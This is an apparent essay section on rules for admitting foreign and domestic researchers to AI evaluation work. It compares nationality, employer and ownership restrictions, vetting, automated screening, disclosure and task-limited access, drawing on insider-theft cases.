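Nationality, employer and ownership rules stop different people. For example, they could affect four honest people who are equally good at their jobs differently: a US citizen who works for ByteDance in California, a Chinese citizen on a work visa at an American evaluation firm, a Chinese-born permanent resident at the same firm, and a British citizen at UK AISI.

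The table applies four rules to them:

- NIST's consortium requires each participant to work through a member organisation that names them in its contract.
- The NIST laboratory limits are those that managers described in early 2026, before NIST told staff that it had no fixed time limit. The table assumes that all four people apply as postdoctoral guests.
- The June 2026 directive required a licence before any foreign person used Anthropic's two newest models.
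- Anthropic's ownership rule bars companies that are more than half owned by firms with headquarters in places such as China.

| Researcher | Consortium rules, 2026 | NIST laboratory limits, as staff described them | June 2026 directive | Anthropic's ownership rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen at ByteDance | Stopped, unless a member names her and NIST agrees | Not covered | No licence needed | Stopped when working for ByteDance |
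| Chinese citizen on a work visa | Allowed if his firm is a member and names him | Three years at most; among the first reviewed | Stopped without a licence | Allowed |
| Chinese-born permanent resident | Allowed if her firm is a member and names her | Probably the same as for the visa holder | No licence needed | Allowed |
| British citizen at UK AISI | Allowed if UK AISI is a member and names him | Three years at most; among the last reviewed | Stopped without a licence | Allowed |

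Anthropic switched the models off for every outside user in June, so all four would have lost access. But the directive itself required a licence for the British government's tester and not for the ByteDance employee, which is odd for a measure that cited the risk of Chinese and Russian military intelligence. Under the ownership rule, the results for these two people are reversed.

The directive also treats the two Chinese-born colleagues at the evaluation firm differently only because one has a green card. The exemption is a sensible way to treat settled immigrants fairly, but it does not measure risk.

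An organiser that excluded anyone who failed any of the four rules would lose the British tester and the visa holder, but would still admit somebody like Gong, an American citizen at an American company. Ding would also have passed the ownership rule, because he worked for Google.

The ByteDance employee is the hardest of the four to judge, because a secret could reach the Chinese government through her employer even if she acted honestly. That risk is a good reason to keep her away from unreleased models, but it hardly justifies excluding her from a discussion about how to word a public test.

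### Checking the individual

In *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Khawam and Schnabel (2026) argue that American AI laboratories can keep recruiting the world's best researchers and still protect national security if they vet staff according to risk. The depth of each check would depend on the job and on facts about the person. The visa holder might need only to prove his identity and employer before writing Mandarin questions for a public test. Before he attacked an unreleased model's safeguards, his firm would also look into his outside income, business interests and recent ties to military universities. An American in the same post should go through the same check, since Gong stole despite being a citizen.

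Ding's case shows the main practical weakness of vetting: people change after they are hired. Reviewers can repeat the check every year, as NIST did with its foreign guests, but that takes staff. A federal watchdog found that the Pentagon had two people overseeing checks on 27,000 research awards for ties to adversaries. If they spent one hour on each award and each worked 2,000 hours a year, the two would need almost seven years.

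Individual judgement can also be prejudiced. A reviewer may see a consulting job in Shanghai as suspicious if the applicant is named Zhang but as useful experience if she is named Smith. An organiser can reduce this risk by writing down its criteria, giving reasons for refusals and letting applicants appeal to someone other than the reviewer. It could also compare refusal rates for people with similar ties but different ethnic backgrounds. These steps don't guarantee fairness, but they let an innocent person make a case, which a ban on a nationality does not.

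The Pentagon will have computers screen the academics it funds for links to China, Sternstein reports. The rules they must apply are fairly subtle. An American researcher does not lose a grant just for publishing a paper with a scientist in China, and officials have to assess the affiliations and outside funding that each applicant has disclosed.

Experts warned that AI could misjudge when research partnerships took place and what they involved. It might flag a professor over a joint project that ended ten years ago and miss a current contract that a Chinese company pays for through an intermediary. Many Chinese scientists also share a name in Roman letters, so it could attribute a stranger's work at a military university to an applicant. Some academics feared a repeat of the China Initiative.

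David Cattler, who led the Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency until September 2025, called such tools "extremely useful" for finding patterns in large datasets but said that human analysts must assess context and intent. His advice is sensible but hard to follow with so few analysts. Suppose, hypothetically, that the software wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 27,000 awards. The two overseers would then have 270 false alarms to investigate. They might miss a real spy while investigating innocent professors, or start to accept the software's results without checking them. The Pentagon could test the software on past cases with known outcomes and publish its rates of false alarms and missed cases.

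All these checks work better if people disclose their ties. Disclosure takes little effort, and organisers can require it of both Americans and foreigners. Ding disclosed nothing and signed a false statement when Google questioned him. But a lie about a second job is much easier to prove than an intention to help a foreign government, and it gives the organiser a clear reason to remove someone, as misrepresentation did in the ByteDance case.

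An unclear form can turn honest mistakes into offences. Scientists who have worked in several countries have more to declare, so they have more chances to leave something out. Even some of NIST's sponsors were unsure what their guests had to report, so it would be unfair to assume the guests knew. A better system would let people correct an omission without penalty and reserve serious punishment for deliberate lies about current ties.

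### Coercion and access by task

Vetting, automated checks and disclosure all deal poorly with coercion. A researcher with an honest record and no undeclared income may still be pressured by an official through her parents in China. This could happen to a permanent resident or a naturalised American as easily as to a visa holder. Reviewers could ask about close relatives in China, but most Chinese-born researchers probably have some. Refusing everyone who does would in effect exclude people by national origin, and it would give researchers a reason to hide any pressure they came under. Employers are more likely to hear about a threat if staff can report it without losing their jobs.

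Giving people only the access their task needs offers some protection even against coercion, because nobody can be forced to hand over something they have never seen. It doesn't require the organiser to predict anyone's loyalty, and it protects equally against a bribed American and a threatened Chinese citizen.

Google restricted its most sensitive files to employees whose work related to them, but Ding was one of those employees. Limiting access by task therefore needs to be combined with monitoring. Google had the records it needed to detect his uploads, but it did not discover a year of them until it had another reason to suspect him. Its automatic checks also missed files that he had converted to PDFs. An evaluation firm could have someone outside the team regularly review large or unusual transfers by everyone with access to secrets, which would be less insulting than monitoring only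 foreign employees.

Splitting up the work makes testing harder. Testers who can't see which attacks colleagues have tried may repeat them, and people who each see only part of a model's behaviour may miss a pattern that someone who saw all of it would notice. Managers could also use task limits to discriminate, by giving every Chinese employee the dull public work and citing security as the reason. To prevent that, they would have to decide each post's access before knowing who would fill it.

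Some people will still need the answer key or the list of unfixed weaknesses. An evaluation firm with 20 staff might have three such people, few enough to interview each of them properly every year.
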